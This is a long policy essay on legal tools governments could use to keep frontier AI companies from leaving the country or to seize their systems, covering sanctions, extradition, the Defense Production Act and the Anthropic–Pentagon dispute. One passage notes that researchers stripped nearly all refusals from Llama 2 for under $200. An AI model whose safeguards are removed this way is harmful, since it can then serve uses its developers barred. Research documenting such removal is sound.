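China has since applied this approach more broadly by issuing tougher rules on outbound investment. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* interprets them as a lasting veto over sales of Chinese start-ups that have moved abroad. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *When Chinese Tech Leaves China, Beijing Follows* warns that the rules could reach investments in any sector. China's securities regulator is also pushing companies to list in Hong Kong through their mainland entity instead of an offshore holding company, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. This keeps the group's top company under Chinese law.

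Other limits are known only from press reports, and none is a published ban on model exports. Sinolytics' *No more middle ground* collects media accounts that officials have informally told the AI developers Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American or other foreign money without clearance. An opinion column in Business Standard mentions reports that the commerce ministry met large technology companies to discuss whether to ban exports of their best models. The column also says legal scholars have discussed a law that could confine frontier models to China or keep them from the public altogether.

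China has not published a general travel ban for AI researchers either, although the press reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had made some employees hand in their passports. Gordon notes that Beijing routinely stops people from leaving the country if it might investigate them.

These controls could also backfire, because a state that makes it too hard for successful companies to leave may end up with fewer companies to control. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders may now set up abroad from the start, before they have anything for Beijing to claim.

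### How the United States controls company sales

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, is the American counterpart of China's review. It examines deals that give a foreigner control of an American business, and some smaller investments in sensitive businesses. If the committee can't resolve a security problem by placing conditions on a deal, the president can block the deal or undo it years later. In 2017 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, bought Musical.ly, a Shanghai-based video app with many American users. TikTok's American business grew partly out of that app, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the business.

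ByteDance did not give up control until early 2026, when a joint venture with majority American ownership took over and ByteDance's share fell below 20%. By then Congress had passed a separate law requiring it to. Chambers stresses that this differed from the Manus case because Congress published its reasons and TikTok could challenge the law all the way to the Supreme Court, which upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The process gave the company more than four years.

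The government can also use a review to stop a company from leaving later. When it let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel in June 2025, it demanded a "golden share" with veto rights. Under the deal, US Steel needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States. A frontier company that took a large foreign investment might have to accept a similar condition.

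However, CFIUS rules generally don't treat a company as foreign if Americans ultimately own most of it. An AI company's American shareholders could therefore swap their shares for shares in a new Norwegian parent, and CFIUS might have no foreign buyer to review. The government would then have to use its emergency powers.

### Freezing a company's assets

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property without a new vote in Congress. It is the basis of most American sanctions.

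The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from abroad. Courts rarely question such a declaration, and Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end one. In August 2023 President Biden declared an emergency over the progress of countries such as China in sensitive technologies, including AI. The investment rules that affected Benchmark rest on that declaration. A president who wanted to stop an American company from leaving would have to identify foreign access to its technology as the threat, because the company itself would be a domestic one.

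The law also applies only to property or transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Courts read this broadly. In 2002 an appeals court upheld a freeze on the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, because the law covered property that an American held for the benefit of foreigners. As Redwood Research argues, a company can hardly leave the country without foreign transactions, since it has to rent a building or buy electricity from somebody abroad. A company that stayed in the United States and dealt only with Americans would be much safer from IEEPA.

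Once the president has authorised sanctions, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can put the company on its list. American banks must then freeze its accounts, and American firms must stop dealing with it. Its cloud suppliers would have to switch off its servers, including any they ran abroad. The company would still own its money but could not spend it without a licence. Anyone who deliberately broke the freeze could go to prison for up to 20 years.

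A freeze works well on cash and contracts but is harder to apply to model weights, because IEEPA does not let the president stop the export of "information or informational materials", in any format or medium. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to protect things like books, films and news. When President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok in 2020, federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because the videos users shared were informational materials.

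No court seems to have decided whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials also covers model weights. A company could argue that weights are plainly information because they are a file of numbers. The government could answer that Congress meant works that people read, watch or listen to, and that weights are closer to a machine part. The exemption also leaves out materials that certain export controls cover, so a standing export rule on weights would help the government. IEEPA is therefore a less certain tool for controlling weights than for controlling money.

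IEEPA also exempts transactions ordinarily incident to travel. The president could use the law to freeze a company's payroll, but not to stop one of its engineers from buying a plane ticket.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include the power to impose tariffs. The ruling left the powers to block, freeze and prohibit in place, because the statute names them. Three of the justices in the majority also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly before a president claims a power of great economic importance. A frontier company would surely cite this reasoning, though it is weaker against a freeze than against a tariff.

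### Why foreign banks would comply

A company on OFAC's list might try to bank in Oslo or Dubai. Its bank there would normally send dollar payments through an account at a bank in New York, and the United States could punish a bank that did this for a sanctioned customer. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid almost $9 billion and lost part of its dollar clearing business for a year.

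Secondary sanctions apply even if the payment is in euros and no American is involved. The United States warns foreign banks that if they serve a sanctioned customer, they may lose their accounts in New York or be sanctioned themselves. A bank then has to weigh one customer, however rich, against all its business in dollars. In December 2023 the United States made this threat to banks that helped Russia's arms industry, and within weeks some Turkish and Chinese banks were turning away Russian payments.

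A friendly host state may not be able to do much to protect a company from another country's sanctions. In 2018, when the United States brought back its sanctions on Iran, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them. Many left Iran anyway, because the EU could fine them for obeying American law but could not make up for the loss of the American market. The French oil company Total gave up a large gas project, and SWIFT, the Belgian network that carries messages between banks, cut off a number of Iranian banks. The United States had backed down over earlier sanctions when its allies protested, but this time it didn't have to, because so many companies complied.

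Sanctions can also make life difficult for people who have their own government's support. In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts, a travel site had cancelled his booking for a hotel in France, and even some European banks had denied him service. A founder who moved to Paris could face the same treatment, even if the French government had promised support.

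The method has not stopped Iran and Russia from selling oil, often in other currencies and through small banks with no American business to lose. An AI company backed by a large state could use the same workarounds, but it would have much more trouble paying a chip maker this way, because the chip maker depends on America.

### Binance, a company with no headquarters

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, tried to avoid having a home state. Changpeng Zhao founded it in China in 2017 and moved it out that year when China closed its exchanges. After trouble with regulators in Japan, he announced a move to Malta, whose regulator later said that it did not supervise the company. Zhao began saying that Binance had no headquarters and that its office was wherever he was.

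American prosecutors said Binance had to register in the United States and check its users for money laundering because it had American customers, so they did not need to find its head office. In 2019 Binance officially sent Americans to a separate American exchange, but it quietly kept many of its biggest American traders. Its system also matched Americans with users in Iran in trades worth nearly $900 million, violating sanctions issued under IEEPA.

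Binance also needed dollars. In February 2023 it suspended dollar bank transfers, shortly after its American banking partner cut back its business with crypto exchanges.

Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and he could have stayed there. In November 2023 he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain proper controls against money laundering. He paid a $50 million fine and resigned as chief executive of Binance. The company also pleaded guilty, agreed to pay $4.3 billion and accepted outside monitors. A judge kept Zhao in the United States until his sentencing, and he then spent four months in custody.

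Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, probably came to the United States because, if he had refused, his company would have lost much of its access to banks and large investors, and he would have been unable to travel safely. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025, which shows that a rich founder may be able to use politics to undo some of what he lost in court. Since January 2026, Binance has run its global exchange under licences from Abu Dhabi.

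Governments would find an AI company without a headquarters easier to reach than Binance was. Binance could run on ordinary rented servers, but a frontier AI company needs enormous data centres, and a government can look up who owns them.

### Tornado Cash and software without an owner

The United States had less success when it tried to sanction software. Tornado Cash is a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared record that thousands of computers keep. It mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where each payment came from. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022 and said people had used it to launder more than $7 billion, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

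Tornado Cash's developers had already given up control of its core program in 2020, when they changed it so that nobody, including themselves, could alter it, switch it off or stop anyone from using it. Six users sued over the sanctions, and a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled for them in November 2024. The court reasoned that IEEPA lets the government block property, which has to be something a person can own, and that nobody could meaningfully own this program because nobody could exclude anyone else from it. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its list in March 2025.

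Courts still convicted two of the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges.

If a company published its model weights for anyone to download and then dissolved itself, OFAC might be unable to sanction the model itself under the New Orleans court's reasoning. That court's rulings bind only federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and another court might disagree. As with export controls, the company would escape only by giving its model away. If it kept the weights and charged for access, it would have property in the ordinary sense, which a government could freeze.

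### Extradition

If a founder breaks the law and leaves, the home state can ask the host state to extradite him. Prosecutors first get an indictment and an arrest warrant, then their government sends a request under a treaty. Police in the host state arrest the founder, and a local court checks that the treaty covers the alleged offence. In most cases the conduct must be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). A minister usually makes the final decision.

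Dual criminality could protect a founder whose only offence was taking model weights abroad without a licence, since many countries have no such crime. But prosecutors can often find another charge. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of Huawei, at Vancouver airport at the United States' request. The case arose from American sanctions on Iran, and Canada no longer had similar sanctions. But the United States accused her of lying to the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, and a Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that this would be fraud in Canada too. A founder who misled a lender about plans to move abroad could face the same kind of charge.

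Meng never stood trial. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest, and all three went home in September 2021, when she reached a deal with American prosecutors. Few host states would detain foreigners over an AI founder's arrest, but one that valued the company's technology enough might.

A founder can also choose a host country that won't extradite him. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, and France does not extradite its own citizens to the United States. But he would still risk arrest when he travelled abroad. Pavel Durov runs the messaging service Telegram from Dubai. When he landed near Paris in August 2024, French police arrested him over crimes committed by Telegram's users, and a judge barred him from leaving France. Within a month, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities more data about suspected criminals. Durov denied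 wrongdoing, and the judge did not fully lift the travel limits until November 2025.

### What a liberal state may do to people who want to leave

Countries other than China also impose exit bans. A French judge barred Durov from leaving France for months, but did so in an open criminal case, and his lawyers could challenge the order. China reportedly barred the Manus founders from leaving while officials reviewed a sale, with no public charge against them and, as far as outsiders know, no hearing.

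The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. It allows exceptions for national security and public order if they are necessary and set out in law. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it.

The American government has several ways to keep an AI researcher in the country. If prosecutors charge him, a judge can take his passport or hold him until trial. If they can't charge him, the State Department might try to revoke his passport, since Americans usually can't lawfully leave without one. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the department could not refuse people passports because of suspected communist ties unless Congress had authorised it. But in 1981 it let the department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents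 abroad. A researcher who only wanted a job in Norway would look more like the people refused passports in the 1958 case. If he planned to build a superintelligence there with what he had learned in California, the government would compare him to Agee.

The United States has gone further with a foreign scientist, Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who had helped found what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 officials revoked his security clearance because they suspected he was a communist, then stopped him when he tried to return to China. They kept him under surveillance until 1955, when they let him leave around the time that China released captured American airmen. He later led China's missile programme. US regulations still let officials stop a foreigner from leaving if he seems likely to take national defence information abroad, although he can ask for a hearing.

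Qian's case shows the risk of such powers. The five-year delay made his knowledge somewhat dated, but it probably also made him more willing to use it for China. In AI, a delay of even one year would make a researcher's knowledge of current methods much less valuable, so a government might be tempted to impose one despite that risk. Doing so would also frighten other foreign researchers, on whom American AI companies depend heavily.

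A liberal state can use taxes as a milder way to discourage departure. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. If a rich founder gives up his citizenship to avoid this, the law taxes him as though he had sold everything he owned the day before. If he held $20 billion of shares that had cost him almost nothing, he would owe about $4.8 billion at the top rate of 23.8%. He could pay the tax and leave. He could also keep his citizenship, move abroad and use what he remembered to start again, unless a court or official had found grounds to stop him in particular.

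## Compelling a company to hand over its systems

Export controls, exit bans and sanctions can keep a company's technology in the country, but they don't let the government use it. A company could stay in Texas, break no rule and still refuse to let the army run its model. In 2026 Anthropic refused part of what the US military wanted, and the government shut it out of military work. This punished the company but did not give the military the model it had asked for.

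### Four meanings of "handing over"

A government that demands a company's AI might want access to a model, a copy of the weights, control of the data centres or the whole company. It needs a different legal power for each.

| What the government wants | Main legal route in the United States | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on the government's terms | A contract, or a priority order under the Defense Production Act | The company may not have to supply a product it doesn't sell |
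| A copy of the weights | Probably a new act of Congress, with compensation | Nobody can reliably undo the copying if a court later objects |
| Control of the data centres | An old seizure law for military supplies, or a new act | Cloud companies own most of them |
| Ownership of the company | A new act of Congress, with compensation | The price could exceed a trillion dollars |

If a company only provides access, it usually still runs the model and can train the next version to refuse certain requests. A government that has the weights can change the model itself. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 to remove nearly all the refusals from the largest version of Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download. A government with Claude's weights could probably do something similar, though it would cost more.

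A state that seized a data centre might still be unable to use the AI models stored there. Soldiers who occupied the New Carlisle data centre, for example, would have Amazon's chips, but Anthropic might have encrypted its weights.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense and was the first frontier company to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The company let the military use Claude for weapons development, foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

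In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. That month American forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The press reported that the forces had used Claude in the operation, and Anthropic raised concerns about it. Defense officials began to ask whether they could rely on the model in combat.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following dates from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Officials threatened to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was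 a danger and the other that it was essential. The next day Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from federal supply chains.

Hegseth made his formal finding on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department. The department relied on FASCSA, a 2018 act on the security of federal purchasing, and on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers military purchasing. Anthropic challenged the FASCSA order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the other measures before Rita Lin, a trial judge in San Francisco.

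| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Lin | Blocked the measures before her while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the FASCSA order |
| 27 August | Judge Lin | Set aside the section 3252 designation |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA order, two to one |

The final rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the two laws define the risk differently. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that a company openly enforcing its contract was not doing that. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment, and said officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

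FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks, however noble its intentions. The department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

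The majority has a point about reliability, since no army wants a system that may refuse an order. But its reading of "manipulate" has no obvious limit, because every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The department could also have dealt with unreliability by cancelling its own contract, but it went further and forbade its contractors to use Claude.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The court does not appear to have decided yet, so the FASCSA order and Lin's ruling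 against the other designation both remain in force.

The two sides still describe the dispute differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but the accounts of the court's opinion mention only the two narrower bans. Freedom Bunker, a partisan site, relays the interview in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) and also cites CNBC as reporting that the military used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

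Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Its revenue still rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The $200 million contract was worth about 1.2% of that quarter's revenue. A threat to stop buying therefore has little force against a company of this size, unless it also scares away the company's other customers. The courts have ruled on the government's power to exclude Anthropic, but not on whether the government could force it to supply Claude.

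### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950, the law behind Hegseth's other threat, lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of their other business. Once an agency marks a contract as "rated", the company must normally accept it and deliver on time. The Act protects the company if other customers sue over the resulting delays. Deliberately refusing is a crime, but the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A court order to comply would put more pressure on the company, because a judge can keep raising the fines for contempt until it obeys.

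The government could almost certainly use a rated order to get ahead of other customers for the Claude that Anthropic already sells. Its power to demand a version without the two bans is much less clear. The Commerce Department's rules let a company turn down a rated order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic would say that a model for all lawful uses is a different product. The government could answer that the Act also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which sounds broad enough to cover computing power and engineers' time. Presidents have hardly used that power in recent decades, so neither side has much precedent to rely on.

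Trump has used the Act this year, though in milder ways. In June, after the Iran war, he invoked it for munitions under a section that covers voluntary agreements among companies, as CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* explains. This is therefore not evidence that he can compel an unwilling firm, although Britzky (2026), in *Trump invokes law to increase weapons production*, described it as forcing companies to make more weapons.

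The Act also lets the government demand records and answers from a company, under oath if necessary, and this power may matter more for superintelligence. In October 2023 President Biden used it to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, along with their safety tests and how they protected their weights. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but a president could issue a similar one without asking Congress. That would help with the company in Texas that exports nothing, because the government would at least find out what the company had built before deciding what to do.

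These powers expire unless Congress renews them. They were due to end on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). An August draft of a stopgap law included an extension (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), and Trump signed the stopgap on 2 September. Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that he invoked the Act on 22 October. So the Act appears to be in force, most likely until 11 December 2026, when the stopgap's funding and several of its other extensions run out.

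Congress sometimes misses such deadlines. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the last 40 years, including one that covered the whole 1991 Gulf War and one that covered October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new rated contracts, but according to the law firm Haynes Boone, they can arguably still place rated orders under contracts signed before it. A company that wanted to refuse a government order might wait for a lapse.

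### Seizure without Congress

The 1950 Act originally let the president requisition property as well, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. His lawyers said the Act's requisition procedure was too slow, so he relied on his general powers as president instead. The companies' managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf.

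Eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and had it from neither. Lawyers now rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was greatest with Congress's approval, doubtful when Congress had been silent, and weakest against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it, so Truman's case was weak. Truman returned the mills and the strike went ahead.

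Congress once gave presidents a general power to requisition property but later took it away, so a president who sent soldiers to seize a frontier company's weights would need another legal basis. The president could cite one narrower law that still exists, a section of the 1948 draft law. It lets the president order a factory to make supplies for the armed forces and, if the owner refuses, take possession of the plant for fair compensation. It covers only supplies that Congress has approved buying exclusively for the armed forces. Nobody seems to have tested whether a data centre counts as a plant or an AI model as a supply.

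The president might also claim that a superintelligence was so dangerous that the government could not wait for Congress to act. Truman made a similar argument during the Korean War and lost, but judges might be more cautious about ruling against the president if officials told them in a closed hearing that a system could disable the country's defences.

### What compensation would cost

Congress can take a company for public use, but the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay the owners "just compensation." Courts normally set this at the market price on the day of the taking, meaning what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller.

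Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion counting only issued shares, or $1.8 trillion including those its staff and others could still receive, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Taking the company at that price would cost between 1.2 and 1.7 times the $1.07 trillion in the House's defence spending bill for 2027 (Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*). If the government borrowed the lower sum at 4%, it would owe $52 billion a year in interest. It would also take on the company's $900.9 billion of commitments, mostly for compute, though it would get the compute in return.

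The cost would depend heavily on which day's share price was used. The next morning the shares briefly fell to $83.46, which at the lower valuation would have saved the government about $180 billion. Officials could also push the price down by threatening the company first. Courts try to ignore price changes caused by the taking itself, but these would be hard to separate from changes caused by ordinary bad news. A company with a secret superintelligence might be underpriced, because investors would not yet know about it.

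The government doesn't have to pay the whole sum in advance, because the Constitution requires only that owners have a reliable way to claim their money. It could also take temporary control of the company and pay rent instead of buying it. When President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917, the government paid the owners a rent that Congress tied to the railways' average income over the previous three years, and it returned the railways in 1920. A young AI company might have little past income, so its shareholders would fight that formula.

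Congress could also take only the founders' special voting share. Doing so might be cheap, because most of the founders' wealth is in their ordinary shares, but it would not give the government control of the board.

The government could pay far less for a copy of the weights than for the whole company, because compensation depends on what the owner loses, and the company could still sell its model to everyone else after the army copied it. Government lawyers would probably base the compensation on a licence fee, while the company would argue that a leak from a government server could destroy its business. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property that the Fifth Amendment protects, so the company would have a good claim to some compensation. But Congress would probably have to authorise the copying first, because the existing law that lets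 the government use patented inventions without permission and pay later doesn't cover trade secrets.

### Making the technology secret

Congress could also control a technology by restricting who may know about it, as it did with nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design and production of these weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Act also made the government the only owner of uranium and plutonium suitable for bombs. Congress let companies build reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964, but it kept the secrecy rule.

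Existing secrecy rules normally would not cover a model that a company trains with its own money for its own customers, because officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, or had someone produce it for the government. To classify such a model, Congress would have to pass a law that treated the weights and training methods of the most advanced systems like nuclear secrets. Every engineer who worked with them would then need a security clearance, and the government could remove anyone from the work by withdrawing their clearance. The company would still own its model but could not move it abroad or show it to a foreign investor.

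Secrecy was easier to impose on nuclear weapons than it would be on AI, because in 1946 the US government already owned the bomb plants and employed or paid most of the people who understood them. AI researchers have published many of their methods, and companies in several countries use them. A secrecy law would therefore protect a particular model's weights better than the general knowledge of how to build models.

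Courts might also limit such a law. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for six months, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the government can use the Atomic Energy Act to stop people from disclosing secrets they worked out for themselves.

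### The Dutch intervention in Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands took control of the chip maker Nexperia without buying it. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and it makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, became the first minister to use a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods. His order barred Nexperia for a year from moving its assets, technology or operations, or changing its senior staff, without his consent. Karremans feared that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving the company's knowledge and production capacity out of Europe.

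Nexperia's European managers went to a commercial court in Amsterdam at about the same time. The court suspended Zhang, gave an independent director the deciding vote on the board and placed almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee. Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which packaged about 70% of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. The Dutch head office stopped sending silicon wafers to its Chinese plant, whose managers said they would no longer take orders from the Netherlands. In November China relaxed its ban after talks with the United States and the Netherlands, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, 50 days after he issued it.

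The court's measures stayed in place. In February 2026 the court kept Zhang suspended and ordered a full investigation into how he had managed the company. By then Nexperia had in practice split into a European and a Chinese business that no longer cooperated.

A state could use the same method on an AI company, by ordering a freeze on transfers and having a court replace the managers. This would be quicker and cheaper than nationalisation, at least at first. The Dutch removed the chief executive within about a week, but they could not enforce their orders at the Chinese factory. If an American company had put half its data centres and a copy of its weights in Saudi Arabia, the US government might likewise gain control of only half the company.

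### Soft nationalization

A government can also gain control gradually, which researchers at Convergence Analysis called "soft nationalization" in 2024. The government leaves the company in private hands but gains influence through contracts, shares and oversight until it can decide the questions it cares about.

Governments usually try a contract first. In 1942 the chemical company DuPont agreed to build and run the plutonium plant at Hanford for the atomic bomb project, charging its costs plus one dollar. The government owned the plant and the plutonium, and DuPont supplied the engineers and managers the army lacked. A frontier company could run a government-owned data centre in the same way, on a classified network and under the army's rules. But the company has to agree. DuPont accepted the job reluctantly in wartime, while Anthropic refused terms that mattered much less to its business.

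The US government has also started to buy shares. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, paid mostly with subsidies it had already promised. It did not ask for a seat on the board. Its single golden share in US Steel gives it more control than its Intel stake does, so control depends more on the rights attached to the shares than on how many the government owns.

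Oversight can be informal. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. The promises Anthropic made to get the June 2026 export order lifted work similarly. A government can add conditions to such arrangements one at a time, and a company that has agreed to each one may have little to challenge in court.

The gradual method suits a company that wants government business, security advice or permission to build power plants. It would work badly in a crisis. If a company announced a superintelligence and the next day refused to talk to the government, a 10% shareholding would not help much.

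### What the government would actually get

If the US government took over an AI company, the employees could still resign, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within five days. They had another employer to go to and a great deal of money at stake, so they might not do the same against a government. But a protest at Google suggests that some AI researchers object to military work in particular. In 2018 thousands of Google employees opposed a military contract to analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew it.

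A government could try to keep the company's staff by offering higher pay, appealing to patriotism or making it illegal for them to use their knowledge elsewhere. It could also let most of them carry on as before under new owners. The more it changed the company's rules, though, the more people it would probably lose.

The weights would be much less useful to a government without the engineers who trained the model. These engineers know which training runs failed, why the data is in a certain order and how to keep 100,000 chips working together, and they have written down only part of this. A government that had only the company's files could run the current model but might struggle to train the next one.

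The current model would also become outdated quickly. If the best closed models stayed only about four months ahead of downloadable ones, a government that seized a model but lost the staff would soon have nothing better than a free download. The company's data centres would keep their value longer, but rivals would be buying newer chips.

These limits weaken as AI does more of the research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, although people still decide what to build. If a model could design its own successor, a government that had the weights and enough compute would need far fewer of the company's researchers and would have less reason to worry about resignations. Seizing a company today would lose much of what makes it valuable, but that might no longer be true once the company had just built a superintelligence, when a government would also have more reason to act.

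### Abuse by the executive

The people who order a seizure may want the system for themselves. A president with a superintelligence and no company to restrain him could use it to spy on his opponents or stay in office. One of Anthropic's two bans covered mass surveillance of Americans, so this worry was part of the dispute from the start.

Presidents have already stretched milder powers. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have used a wartime law to subsidise favoured industries. In October 2026, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call reported in *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* that the latest money was going to a gas pipeline. Seventeen former security officials who had served under presidents of both parties made a similar complaint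 about Anthropic's exclusion, telling the D.C. Circuit that its ruling would let this and future administrations "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

The government's defenders reply that private executives have no better claim to such power. Emil Michael welcomed the September ruling because no company would now "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. This is a good argument for giving elected officials the final say over military AI. It is a weaker argument for letting one official decide alone, and Congress has never voted on the terms Hegseth demanded.

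Courts and statutes sometimes limit these powers. Truman obeyed the Supreme Court in 1952, and Judge Lin set aside one of the two measures against Anthropic. A president must go back to Congress when a power expires, and the duty to pay compensation discourages the government from taking property on a whim.

Courts can be slow, however. Lin blocked part of the government's action within a month, but her final ruling came 177 days after Hegseth's formal finding. The D.C. Circuit took 206 days, and by then the deadline for removing Claude from military systems had passed. A judge who rules late can still return a steel mill or unfreeze a bank account. But if officials have already copied a company's weights, she can order them to delete the files, and neither she nor the company could be sure that no copy remained.

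A law on seizing AI systems should therefore require a court's approval before officials copy anything. Officials could have to show a judge what they want and why, much as police do to get a warrant to search a house. The law could also forbid particular uses, such as surveillance of Americans, and require a report to Congress within days. American judges already approve secret surveillance requests at short notice, so the court's review need not take long. Since copying weights takes about an hour, the judge should be able to order the company to leave its systems untouched while she decides.

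## Licensing and access to markets

The company in Texas that exports nothing would be easier to stop if it had needed a licence to train its model. Under a licensing rule, a company may not train, run or sell a system above some threshold until an authority agrees, and the authority can later withdraw its agreement. A reporting duty only requires the company to tell the government what it is doing or what went wrong, so the company can carry on unless officials act.

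A manufacturer can't deliver a new airliner model to American airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the model in March 2019 and did not let it fly again until November 2020. Licensing also depends on good inspection, and the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work.

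### The parts of a licence

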